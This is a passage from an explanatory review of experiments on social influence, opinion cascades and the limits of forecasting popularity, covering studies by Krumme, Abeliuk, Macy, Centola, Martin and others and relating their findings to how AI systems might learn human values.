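In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) used data from the original experiment to measure each song's appeal and quality. Appeal is the chance that someone clicks on a song after seeing its title and band name. Quality is the chance that someone who has heard the song then downloads it, so it measures only how often listeners wanted to keep the song. In the independent group, appeal accounted for about 1% of the differences in quality, so an attractive title was little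 help in predicting whether people would like the song.

They then built a model in which popularity affects only the first decision. The chance that the next listener tries song i is proportional to

Vᵢ × (αAᵢ + Dᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the visibility of the song's current position on the screen, Aᵢ is its appeal and Dᵢ is its downloads so far. The listener then downloads it with a fixed probability equal to its quality. This is an elaborate Pólya urn, in which appeal supplies the starting balls and every download adds one. The number α sets how many balls there are at the start, and so how long appeal can hold out against popularity.

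Krumme and colleagues chose the value of α that best fitted each version of the experiment. It was 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked list. A typical world had about 1,000 downloads in all. In the ranked version, then, other people's choices came to outweigh the songs' own appeal after about a fifth of the downloads, but in the grid this happened only near the end. With these values, simulated markets came close to the real ones:

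| | Gini coefficient, simulated | Gini coefficient, real | Unpredictability, simulated | Unpredictability, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.0072 | 0.0080 |
| Ranked list | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.0120 | 0.0127 |

An unpredictability of 0.0127, or about 1.3 percentage points, is a lot when the average song had a share of only 2.1%.

Krumme and colleagues concluded that social influence affected what people tried but not what they thought of it. Part of their argument is weak. They found no link between appeal and quality and took this as a sign that influence does not alter perceived quality, but the finding comes from people who saw no counts and so could not have been influenced by them. The simulations are better evidence because they show that the worlds could have diverged about as much as they did with every song's quality held constant. They do not prove that quality was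 constant, especially since the researchers tuned α to match the results.

The false-ranking experiment supports the same conclusion, since people kept about the same fraction of the songs they tried whether they saw inverted counts or none. However, the inverted list steered people towards less popular songs, which might have been expected to lower that fraction, so a small effect on liking is still possible. Neither experiment shows whether hearing a hit fifty times changes someone's taste, because each participant visited only once.

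If attention varied and taste mostly did not, collecting more data of the same kind will not make the worlds agree. Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked version from 2,500 listens to 100,000. Without social influence, the differences between worlds almost vanished, with unpredictability falling to 0.00005, but with influence it was still 0.0083. Each world had settled on its own popular songs, and further listeners mostly kept those songs popular. People did find better songs over time, as downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, but different worlds still favoured different songs.

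### Changing the order of the list

A popularity ranking can keep a weaker song on top. Suppose 40% of people who hear song A download it, compared with 50% for song B. People would be equally likely to click on either song if position had no effect, but they are twice as likely to click on the one ranked first. The songs have nearly equal download counts, but A is one download ahead by luck, so it ranks first. Of the next 100 listens, A gets about 67 and B about 33. This gives A about 27 new downloads and B about 17, so A's lead grows. If B had ranked first, it would have gained about 33 downloads and A about 13.

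This can be detected from data the website already has. A's 27 downloads came from 67 listens and B's 17 from 33, so the download rates show that B is better liked even though A has more downloads. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) used this idea in simulations based on Krumme's model. A program estimated each song's quality from its downloads and listens, starting with a sample of ten listeners per song and updating the estimates as more data came in. It then put the songs in the order with the most expected downloads from the next visitor, based on their appeal, position, popularity and estimated quality.

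Abeliuk and colleagues simulated 400 worlds, each with 50 songs and 20,000 listens. When quality and appeal were unrelated, the best song won clearly under their new ranking, and the worlds hardly differed. Under a ranking by downloads, the best song sometimes got very few downloads. They attributed this to using social influence twice, in the displayed counts and in the order of the list. In a harder case, where the best songs had the least attractive titles, one of the four best songs won under their ranking, but which one depended on chance. Those songs were almost equally good, so listeners had little to lose from this.

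Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2016), in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets*, studied a simpler rule that ranks products by quality alone. They proved that in their model the best product almost surely ends up with the whole market. Visitors can still see and follow what others chose, but their copying now reinforces a lead the product would have had anyway. The proof covers the long run, and real markets may not last long enough to reach that outcome.

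The idea has also been through a test with real people. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, recruited 1,621 people through online advertisements and showed them ten science stories. Each person chose one story to read and could then recommend it. There were 16 separate worlds of about 100 people, four for each way of presenting the list:

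| Order of stories | Recommendations visible? | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

A different story won in each of the four worlds ranked by popularity, and two of the winners were stories that readers were relatively unlikely to recommend. In the four worlds that combined quality ranking with visible recommendations, two stories won twice each, and readers liked them about equally. Unpredictability was significantly lower in these worlds than under popularity ranking (p < 0.01).

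The experiment also tested more directly whether influence changes how much readers like a story. For every story, readers were about equally likely to recommend it whatever its position in the list and whichever ranking they saw, and none of the differences were statistically significant. With only about 160 readers per story, the test could easily have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

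The case for quality ranking is weaker than the significance test suggests. Each ranking had only four worlds, and the test counted overlapping pairs of worlds as separate observations, as Epstein and colleagues did with their ganimals. More seriously, Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every world ranked by quality showed the same order at any moment, which alone would make those worlds more alike. A real website can estimate quality only from its own visitors, and an early mistake could keep a good story low on the list, where too few people would read it to correct the estimate.

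Even so, some of the unpredictability in these markets clearly came from their design. People with the same tastes can produce erratic hits or fairly consistent ones, depending on how a website orders its list. How predictable a song's success is therefore depends on how people come across it. For value learning, a record of what people saw and tried is more useful than a longer chart of what they chose, because it lets a system distinguish a song that few people liked from one that few people heard. But a download rate is still an average over an audience. A song that a third of listeners love and the rest dislike will rank below one that half of them mildly enjoy, and a better ranking will put them in that order more reliably.

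## Do moral and political opinions also depend on who speaks first?

Visitors to Music Lab had little at stake, since the bands were unknown and anyone who downloaded a poor song lost only a few minutes. People might resist the crowd more when a question touches on what they think is right, and a system meant to learn human values has to deal with such questions.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) repeated the multiple-worlds design with political and cultural opinions. They wanted to know why opinions on unrelated issues line up by party in the United States, so that someone's view of sexual morality helps to predict their view of military spending. Each party's positions may follow from deeper values that its supporters share, or the first few supporters to take a position may have happened to lean one way and the rest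 followed.

### Twenty issues in ten worlds

The researchers recruited 4,581 people online for two experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The first experiment surveyed 2,271 people on 20 unfamiliar issues that might become controversial in future, such as robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers asked people which party they identified with, then assigned them at random to ten worlds of about 230 people each.

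In eight of these worlds, a statement appeared in blue if the Democrats who had already answered were more likely to agree with it, in red if the Republicans were, and in purple if both were equally likely to. People then gave their own opinion, "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", and their answers updated the colour for the next person in that world. In the other two worlds, everyone saw the statements in purple and answered independently.

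The colours had a modest effect on each answer. People sided with the majority of their own party's earlier respondents 62% of the time with the colours and 51% without them. But the effect built up. Macy and colleagues measured the gap between the parties as the share of Democrats who agreed with a statement minus the share of Republicans who did. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average size of the gap was about 10 percentage points in the independent worlds and 29 in the influence worlds. Among everyone else, it was 8 points in the independent worlds and 21 in the influence worlds.

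No gap between the parties in the independent worlds was statistically significant. But in one of the influence worlds, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, and the positions were reversed on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A commentator in that world could easily have explained this pattern by saying that Republicans value tradition.

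The explanation would have failed in a different world, because which party agreed more depended on the world for 13 of the 20 issues. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while the reverse happened in four others. Macy and colleagues also report that the parties had swapped sides in 49% of all comparisons between two influence worlds, close to the 50% that tossing a coin for each issue in each world would give. The count of 13 must leave out the weaker reversals, because the 49% figure could not have been above 37% if the other seven issues had never changed sides.

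On average, the size of the gap on an issue differed by 0.28 between two influence worlds. The paper reports a difference of only 0.006 between random halves of the independent group, which looks like an error or a different measure, because chance alone should make two halves of 463 people differ by about 0.07. The difference between influence worlds is still about four times that 0.07.

Who answered first mattered a great deal. The gap among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, so it accounted for about 45% of the differences in how issues turned out. The gap in the independent worlds had a correlation of only 0.18 with the results, which accounts for 3%. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.43, or 18%, for what seems to be the same comparison, which is still far less than 45%. The first ten did not answer fully independently,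 because the second person already saw a colour that the first had set.

The independent worlds predicted the results poorly partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose issues on which the parties hardly differed, and a survey of 463 people measures such small differences poorly. Better data on people's independent opinions would probably have improved the forecast somewhat, but it could not have predicted opposite results for the same issue in different worlds.

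Which opinions went together also depended on chance. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), and in another they tended to believe it (0.20). Of the 190 possible pairs of issues, 129 had a significant correlation in at least one influence world. But on average, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those of another. This complicates value learning because a natural way to find someone's values is to look for what connects their opinions. A system that did so here would have found a different ideology in each world, even though the people were the same on average.

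### When an early lead lasts

The experiment provides little evidence about firm moral commitments. Macy and colleagues tested the statements beforehand and kept those on which people had the least prior opinion, although none was completely free of it. They accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments inform opinions on subjects like reproductive rights. Their claim is about new controversies on which people have not yet made up their minds.

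Even on those issues, the strength of social influence depended on what people were asked to think about. In the second experiment, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree more with each statement. Before predicting, those in the influence worlds had to choose an explanation for their party's apparent position. They gave their own opinion last. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but the influence weakened. People went against the trend in 38% of their predictions and then tended to give opinions that matched those predictions. The results now had a correlation of 0.69 with opinions in the independent worlds and only 0.42 with those of the first ten people. Macy and colleagues suspect that looking for an explanation drew attention to the issue itself. If so, a system that asks people for their reasons may learn more about their own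 views than one that asks only whether they agree, though the researchers did not set out to test this.

The survey may have exaggerated influence by reminding people of their party at every question. On the other hand, it left out news, campaigns and conversations with friends. The answers were also anonymous clicks that committed nobody to anything, so some people may have been showing support for their party without changing their minds.

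The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that early accidents may wear off if enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best, even while many others follow it. In his reanalysis of Music Lab, the worlds with social influence drifted towards those without it. Macy and colleagues looked for a similar drift in their data and found none, though they could not rule it out over a longer run. They had also designed their survey to make drift less likely. Music Lab displayed exact download counts, so every download of an unpopular song made it look a little better to the next visitor. In the survey, a statement's colour changed only when the lead changed hands.

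Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out when such a lead can last. Suppose that if people knew opinion so far was evenly divided, 45% would agree with a proposal and 55% would disagree. The difference in appeal, d, is 0.10. Suppose also that some people side with the majority, however small it is. If agreement is just ahead, 55% of newcomers agree, and if it is just behind, only 35% do. That jump of 0.20 is the marginal majority effect, M. Agreement can then keep an early lead, even though it is the less appealing side, because 55% of newcomers continue to agree.

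If the proposal were less appealing, so that only 35% would agree when opinion was evenly divided, d would be 0.30. With the same jump, a narrow lead would raise agreement only to 45%, so the lead would disappear. Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that the less appealing option can stay ahead in the long run whenever M is larger than d. They reanalysed three multiple-worlds experiments, on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste. Early leads for the less appealing option generally lasted where M was larger than d and disappeared where it was not. Because the reanalysis used existing data, it explains the earlier findings but does not independently replicate them.

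The rule also helps explain why firm commitments are different. M and d cannot add up to more than 1, so M cannot exceed d once more than 75% of people would choose the same side when the sides are level. This is why a narrow majority for legalising theft would not last. A society can also be evenly divided on a moral question even though hardly anyone would change their answer on learning which side was ahead. M is then close to zero, and the split stays near even whoever speaks first, provided influence does not grow much with the size of the lead.

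### Friends who already agree

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether an opinion has spread from one person to another. People tend to associate with others like themselves (homophily), and similar people often do the same things without influencing one another.

Suppose that half of a town cares about animals, and everyone's closest friend feels the same way they do. Those who care have a 40% chance of signing a petition against factory farming, and the rest have a 10% chance. Nobody looks at what anyone else does. If a person's friend has signed, there is an 80% chance that both of them care about animals, so the chance that the person signs is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If the friend has not signed, the same calculation gives 22%. Friends of signers are therefore about one and a half times as likely to sign as friends of non-signers, even though nobody has influenced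 anyone else.

Researchers could compare people who cared equally about animals if they could measure that concern, but people choose friends for many reasons that no database records. Shalizi and Thomas showed in 2011 that when unrecorded traits affect both friendships and behaviour, observation alone generally cannot separate influence from similarity. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem, since the keener of two like-minded friends may act sooner. Even the Spotify researchers' estimate of influence, which allowed for shared taste in music, may therefore include some similarity they could not measure.

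According to *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, homophily can also amplify chance correlations, which could help explain how unrelated opinions come to belong to the same party.

### A first vote, a donation and a signature

Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the influence at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in 2013 on a news website similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they altered the starting ratings of randomly chosen comments in a set of 101,281. MIT News reported that an artificial positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for a comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

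Artificial negative votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also positive votes from readers who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether this happened because the website was generally friendly.

In Music Lab, social influence mostly changed which songs people tried. The news experiment gives some evidence that it can also change what people think of something they are already looking at. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the higher ratings could have come from different people voting or from the same kinds of people voting more favourably. The researchers found little sign that the artificial votes attracted different voters, but the proportion of positive votes did change within groups of similar users. They concluded that changes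 of opinion were at least part of the cause. However, voting on a comment is a much smaller matter than taking a moral position.

The effect also varied by subject. Positive votes led to more positive votes on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the subjectivity or the emotional content of a topic made the difference, but the experiment did not settle this.

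Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) gave people an arbitrary first success on four websites and waited to see whether more would follow. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a release from University College London, gives the results:

| Website | What the researchers gave | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | A donation | 39% | 70% |
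| Epinions (product reviews) | A favourable rating | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award to a productive editor | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 52% | 66% |

"Success" differed by website. On Kickstarter it meant at least one further donation, and on Change.org at least one further signature.

*On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014) describes a second Kickstarter experiment, in which 32% of projects with no artificial donation attracted further funding, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The returns diminished rapidly, perhaps because the first donation had already reassured people that a project was serious. Watts cautioned that these websites are simple compared with careers or social trends, where nobody could ethically hand out success at random.

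Of the four, only the petitions bear directly on political opinion, and their evidence was the weakest. Petitions that received the 12 signatures gained another 2.32 on average, compared with 1.74 for the rest, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger test in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They posted 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality and had 5, 23, 41 or 59 real supporters sign each one at the start.

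When the researchers excluded people who signed more than one petition, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and petitions that started with 59 gained 0.81. The trend was statistically significant but very small. At that rate, it takes about 150 initial signatures to attract one more. When the researchers included repeat signers, one of whom signed 321 of the 400 petitions, the trend was no longer significant.

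A petition's demand mattered about as much as the number of names already on it. Petitions for a tax on millionaires gained 0.37 more signatures than petitions for a higher capital gains tax, slightly more than the difference in signatures gained between petitions that started with 59 signatures and those that started with 5. The experiment measured only the effect of seeing strangers' signatures. A petition that becomes popular also moves to the front page, and friends pass it on, so the total advantage of an early lead is probably larger. But van de Rijt and colleagues warn against exaggerating the role of herding in political success, and their result is a reason for caution about the dramatic reversals in Macy's survey.

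### Overturning a convention

Early speakers can lose their advantage if a later group is persistent enough. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both people typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

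The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members had adopted the new name by the end. In the five where it made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% had. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success, much as in Granovetter's riot.

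A minority can win because people judge what is normal from a limited number of recent meetings. Centola and colleagues modelled each participant as remembering about 12 meetings and choosing the name the next partner was most likely to use. If 20% of a group uses the new name, there is only about a 0.4% chance that it came up in most of someone's last 12 meetings. If 25% uses it, the chance is 1.4%, more than three times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch.

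The 25% threshold comes from ten small groups that had no attachment to the old name, and Centola and colleagues do not expect it to apply everywhere. In their model, a bias towards the established convention raised the threshold only slightly, but they did not test a convention that people considered morally right. They also point out that governments and companies could use committed minorities to shift what seems normal online.

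These groups are an extreme case of behaviour that reveals almost nothing about preferences. Everyone in a group used the same name round after round, but only because they wanted to match their partners. Some social norms may work the same way. If so, a system that sees everyone follow a norm can learn what people expect of one another, but it cannot infer that they like the norm.

### Values that outlast opinions

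Political divisions can be durable. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) cites a 2023 Gallup study of 24 major issues in the United States, which found that the gap between the parties had persisted or widened on all of them. This durability does not show that the divisions reflect deep values, because an accidental division can also last once people have taken sides. Established positions also sometimes reverse. Party leaders are early speakers whom millions of people hear, and Macy and colleagues mention the political scientist John Zaller's example of President Nixon, a Republican. After Nixon introduced wage and price controls in 1971, ordinary Republicans promptly changed their minds about them.

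Broad values seem steadier than positions on particular issues. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish abstract values from short-term wants, practical goals and people's sense of identity. They cite research that found people in many cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Other work they cite found that these values persist over time and influence economic and social choices.

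Values do change slowly, and Kanwal and Tran also cite large cross-national surveys in which differences between generations are closely linked to economic security and the stability of institutions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values, so a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. On this account, values depend on history through wars, booms and depressions that affect millions of people, not through the opinions of whoever answered first.

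This is good news for value learning, with two reservations. A society's average can stay the same while many individuals change in opposite directions, so stable survey results do not prove that each person's values are stable. Broad values also do not determine what someone will think about a new issue. A person who cares about security might support using genetic information because it could help catch criminals, or oppose it because insurers could misuse it. Macy and colleagues assigned people to their ten worlds at random, so the same broad values should have been about equally common in each. Even a system with perfect information about those values could not have predicted, before anyone answered, which party would favour licensing jurors.

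## How much of what becomes popular can be forecast, and is the rest irreducible?

In the experiments described so far, knowing people's tastes and values was not enough to predict which song or opinion would win. But those experiments used unknown bands and unfamiliar issues, so they left out much of what real forecasters know, such as how famous a singer already is. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues, including Duncan Watts, who had helped to run Music Lab, asked how well anyone could forecast success with far more information. They wanted to separate errors caused by missing data or a poor model from errors caused by chance.

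They considered only forecasts based entirely on what people could know before the process began. A studio that predicts a film's total earnings after its opening weekend has an easier task.

### Skill, luck and explained variance

Martin and colleagues treat success as a mixture of skill and luck. Skill, Q, covers every stable feature of an item and its setting that helps it succeed, such as a catchy tune, a famous singer or a fashionable subject. Luck is whatever else affects success, S. For someone who knows every item's skill, the share of the differences in success that remains unexplained is

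F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

The denominator of F is the variance of success, the average squared distance between each item's success and the overall average. The numerator is the variance among items of equal skill, averaged over all skill levels. F is 0 if skill decides everything and 1 if luck does. The best possible forecast for an item is the average success of items with the same skill, so the R² of a perfect model, the share of variance it explains, is 1 − F.

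Suppose that two songs come out in two separate worlds:

| Song | Downloads in world 1 | Downloads in world 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The overall average is 50. The four results differ from it by 40, 0, 40 and 0, so the variance is (1,600 + 0 + 1,600 + 0) / 4 = 800. A forecaster who knows everything about the songs, but not which world will occur, should predict 70 for A and 30 for B. Each forecast is off by 20 in both worlds, which leaves a variance of 400. F is therefore 400/800, or 0.5, and no forecaster can get an R² above 0.5. If A had 70 downloads in both worlds and B had 30 in both, F would be 0.

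A real market runs only once, so nobody can calculate F for it in this way. Researchers instead build the best model they can and measure its R². If the R² is 0.48, at least 48% of the variance was predictable. The other 52% may be luck, or a better model may explain some of it.

### Forecasting retweets

Martin and colleagues used Twitter because it offered more data than almost any other market. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, and counted their retweets until the end of March. Fewer than 3% of the tweets were retweeted ten or more times. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week. Random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, were the most accurate.

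| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's website, subject and past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | About 0.2 |
| The user's past success as well | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

A user's past success, measured as the average number of retweets on their last 200 tweets, predicted a tweet's popularity almost as well as all the information combined. Adding the tweet's content, or how well it matched the user's usual topics, made hardly any difference.

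The best forecasts depended mostly on who was tweeting. The formula counts a large following as skill, although the user may have gained it partly through earlier luck. A high R² would therefore not have shown that success reflected people's tastes.

For value learning, the low figure for content matters more than the 0.48. If content accounts for less than 5% of the differences in retweets, then retweet counts are weak evidence of how much people like the content. The measures of content were coarse, since a subject label does not distinguish a good article from a bad one. But they also included how many retweets earlier tweets with the same link had received, and even that improved the predictions very little.

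To see how well a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had an enormous number of connections. One user shares an item, each connected user has a fixed chance of sharing it, and this repeats until the item stops spreading. An item's infectiousness, R₀, is the average number of people each sharer gets to share it. The researchers ran the process 1,000 times for each combination of starting user and infectiousness, 8 billion times in all. Repeating it from the same starting conditions let them measure the formula's numerator directly.

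The perfect forecaster's R² was 0.93 when all items were equally infectious, at about the level real tweets seemed to have. R² fell to 0.60 when infectiousness averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% from item to item, even though the forecaster knew every item's exact value.

This is surprising, because in the two-song example a bigger gap between A and B would have made forecasting easier. Martin and colleagues think the likely reason is that more infectious items spread more erratically. The simplest models of contagion support this. If the number of people each sharer infects follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent chance events) with mean R₀, an item reaches 1/(1 − R₀) people on average, with a variance of R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average reach by only 14% but the standard deviation by 50%. A market with some highly infectious items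 therefore has more successes that nobody can forecast precisely.

Real forecasters also have to estimate infectiousness. In another set of simulations, R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues concluded that their models were probably already close to the practical limit for Twitter.

The simulations cannot establish that by themselves. They treated each person's decision to share as a coin toss, so some luck was certain to remain. In real life, someone may fail to share an article because they are asleep, which a forecaster could in principle know. The simulated network also had no groups of friends with similar tastes, and no one needed to see an item several times before sharing it. Martin and colleagues expected the general pattern to survive in a more realistic model but accepted that the numbers might change.

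### Forecasts made after the spread begins

Forecasts improve greatly once an item has started to spread. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 public photos that Facebook users had posted in June 2013 and others had reshared at least five times. About half of the photos that reach any given number of reshares go on to double it, so guessing whether a photo will double is right about half the time. Using data from the first five reshares, the researchers' model predicted with 80% accuracy whether a photo would reach ten. Accuracy was 78% using only the timing of those reshares and 56% using only the photo's content. The model was more accurate for photos that already had more reshares, even though they needed more new reshares to double.

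Cheng and colleagues also looked at 983 sets of identical photos that different people and pages had uploaded. Usually one or a few copies spread widely and the rest hardly spread, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79. Yet given the early spread of ten copies, the model was right 50% of the time about which would become largest, compared with 10% for guessing. The picture could not have helped, since it was the same in every copy. This is a less clean test than Music Lab, because the copies started with different audiences, and those uploaded earlier tended to do better.

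Pólya's urn shows why forecasts improve so much once early results are observed. Before the first draw, every final share of red is equally likely, so no forecast can explain any of the variance in final shares between urns. After n draws, the current share of red explains n/(n + 2) of that variance, so R² is 0.5 after two draws, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. The forecast improves only because the results of early luck are now in the data. The forecaster has learned nothing about why someone might prefer red, because the urn contains no such reason.

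Martin and colleagues call this "peeking", which in their words amounts to saying that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". Such a prediction helps a company decide which film to advertise for a second week, but it does not help a studio decide which film to make. For the same reason, a system that can predict tomorrow's chart from today's may be poor at predicting what people would have chosen without a chart.

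*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of four online platforms in which researchers predicted an item's popularity with over 70% accuracy using only the time it took to reach its first five adopters. On Twitter, accuracy was 83%. Accuracy fell quickly when the researchers removed timing information.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Martin's R² of 0.48. Cheng and colleagues predicted which of two outcomes would occur and excluded photos with fewer than five reshares, whereas Martin and colleagues tried to predict the exact number of retweets for tweets that mostly got very few. Changing the question can make the same process look much more predictable. When Cheng and colleagues' model only had to distinguish the top quarter of photos from the bottom quarter, its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

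### Have newer models done better?

Forecasters now have models that can read a post and look at its pictures, which could make the content more informative. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, built such a model and tested it on discussions from the social network Bluesky and three Reddit communities. It first saw only the original post and some context, such as the time of posting. It then also saw the replies from the first few minutes or hours. The table gives its error in forecasting how many people would eventually take part:

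| Community | Error from the post alone | Error after watching | Time watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.44 | 0.25 | 20 minutes |
| r/AMA (questions and answers) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1 hour |
| r/Gaming | 1.69 | 0.61 | 90 minutes |
| r/Futurology | 1.86 | 0.44 | 3 hours |

These are squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times too high or too low a forecast is. On r/Futurology, the typical error fell from a factor of about four to about two. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the sample, because the researchers dropped discussions that finished before the watching period ended.

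Likes were harder to forecast than participation. On r/Gaming, watching a discussion for 90 minutes reduced the error for likes by only 20%, compared with 64% for the number of participants. The text mattered more for likes, and hiding it from the model raised the error by about 16% across the two communities tested. That text included early replies as well as the post, so the result does not show how well the post alone would have predicted likes.

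Sahu and colleagues also tested language models on the Bluesky discussions. They asked the models directly for a forecast, gave them four similar posts as examples, or trained them on past discussions. The specialised model did better than the language models at every stage, including when only the original post was available. Asking directly worked worst. Other language models might do better, but being able to read a post well was not enough here.

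*Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025) reports more encouraging results for forecasts made before any audience data existed. Language models given catalogue information about films predicted hits significantly better than simpler methods. Tests of this kind need films released after the model's training, since otherwise the model may reproduce from its training data which ones succeeded.

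There is no good evidence yet that the ceiling has moved. An error on a logarithmic scale cannot be converted into an R² for raw counts, and doing better than a simple method on films doesn't show how far Martin's 0.48 could rise. To find out, someone would have to test a newer model on the same kind of tweets, with the same restriction on its inputs. Observing the start of the spread still improves forecasts a great deal, as it did in 2014.

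### What "irreducible" can mean

Researchers use the word "irreducible" for different kinds of error. In its weakest sense, it means that an error cannot be removed with the data at hand. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way. It examines attempts to predict teenagers' school grades from 12,942 facts about their childhood. The best attempt reached an R² of only 0.19. If two children have identical records but different grades, no algorithm that uses only those records can predict both grades correctly. If the survey had included another question, the answers might have distinguished the two children, and the error would no longer be irreducible.

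Some of the facts a forecaster needs do not exist yet when the forecast is made. Charles, one of the teenagers, reported an average grade of 1.75 at age 15. The best algorithm had predicted 3.15. His family said in interviews that he had been attending an online school from the basement that term and often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. The algorithm's data ended when he was nine, and no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded these later events. The error is therefore irreducible relative to anything people could have known beforehand.

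The strongest meaning of "irreducible" is that the outcome was not determined at all. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so was uncertain of nothing. If some events are indeterminate in principle, even that intellect would sometimes be wrong.

A better survey of canteen customers could show who is short of money, but no survey taken in the morning can record whose meeting will end early. A forecaster who waits until five past twelve can look at the queue instead of predicting it. Whether that queue was already inevitable at nine is a question for physics or philosophy, and the answer doesn't affect how the kitchen plans.

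Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, would keep the word "irreducible" for error that comes from inherent randomness. They attribute the rest to a lack of knowledge, which can be reduced. The model may have the wrong form, the data may describe the inputs badly or leave some out, and the outcome may be poorly measured. Inherent randomness cannot be measured separately, so they argue that nobody can know how close a forecast is to its limit. They recommend saying only how predictable something is with current data and methods.

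### Is the problem chance or missing data?

Because similar groups of people with the same songs produced different hits in Music Lab, Salganik and colleagues made the stronger claim that the unpredictability was "inherent to the process" and that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. They suggested that experts fail to pick hits because a market in which people influence one another does more than add up the preferences people already have.

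Watts went further in The New York Times' *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007). He argued that a song's success depends heavily on the first few people to arrive, who arrive at random and might choose differently from one moment to the next. He concluded that no amount of information or computing could predict a hit, because "it wasn't necessarily going to happen at all". Even a song that was among the five most popular when people chose alone had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five under social influence.

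The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that nobody can forecast such things but gives a different reason. *The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein, 2024) lists several predictions that AI could not have made, such as saying in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. "The reason lies not in randomness, but in an absence of adequate data", he writes, emphasising the huge number of causes and the importance of social interactions. He developed the argument in a book, *Imperfect Oracle* (2025).

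The title of the earlier paper refers to the socialist calculation debate, a twentieth-century dispute among economists about whether a central planner could run an economy as well as markets do. Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never collect the knowledge they would need, because it was scattered among millions of people. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the paper, Sunstein relies particularly on a 1964 essay in which Hayek wrote of the "actual impossibility" of explaining or predicting events in a sufficiently complex system. Sunstein thinks AI faces the same problem as Hayek's planners, and that the two debates are one. He concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, but thinks nobody could ever collect or process so much data.

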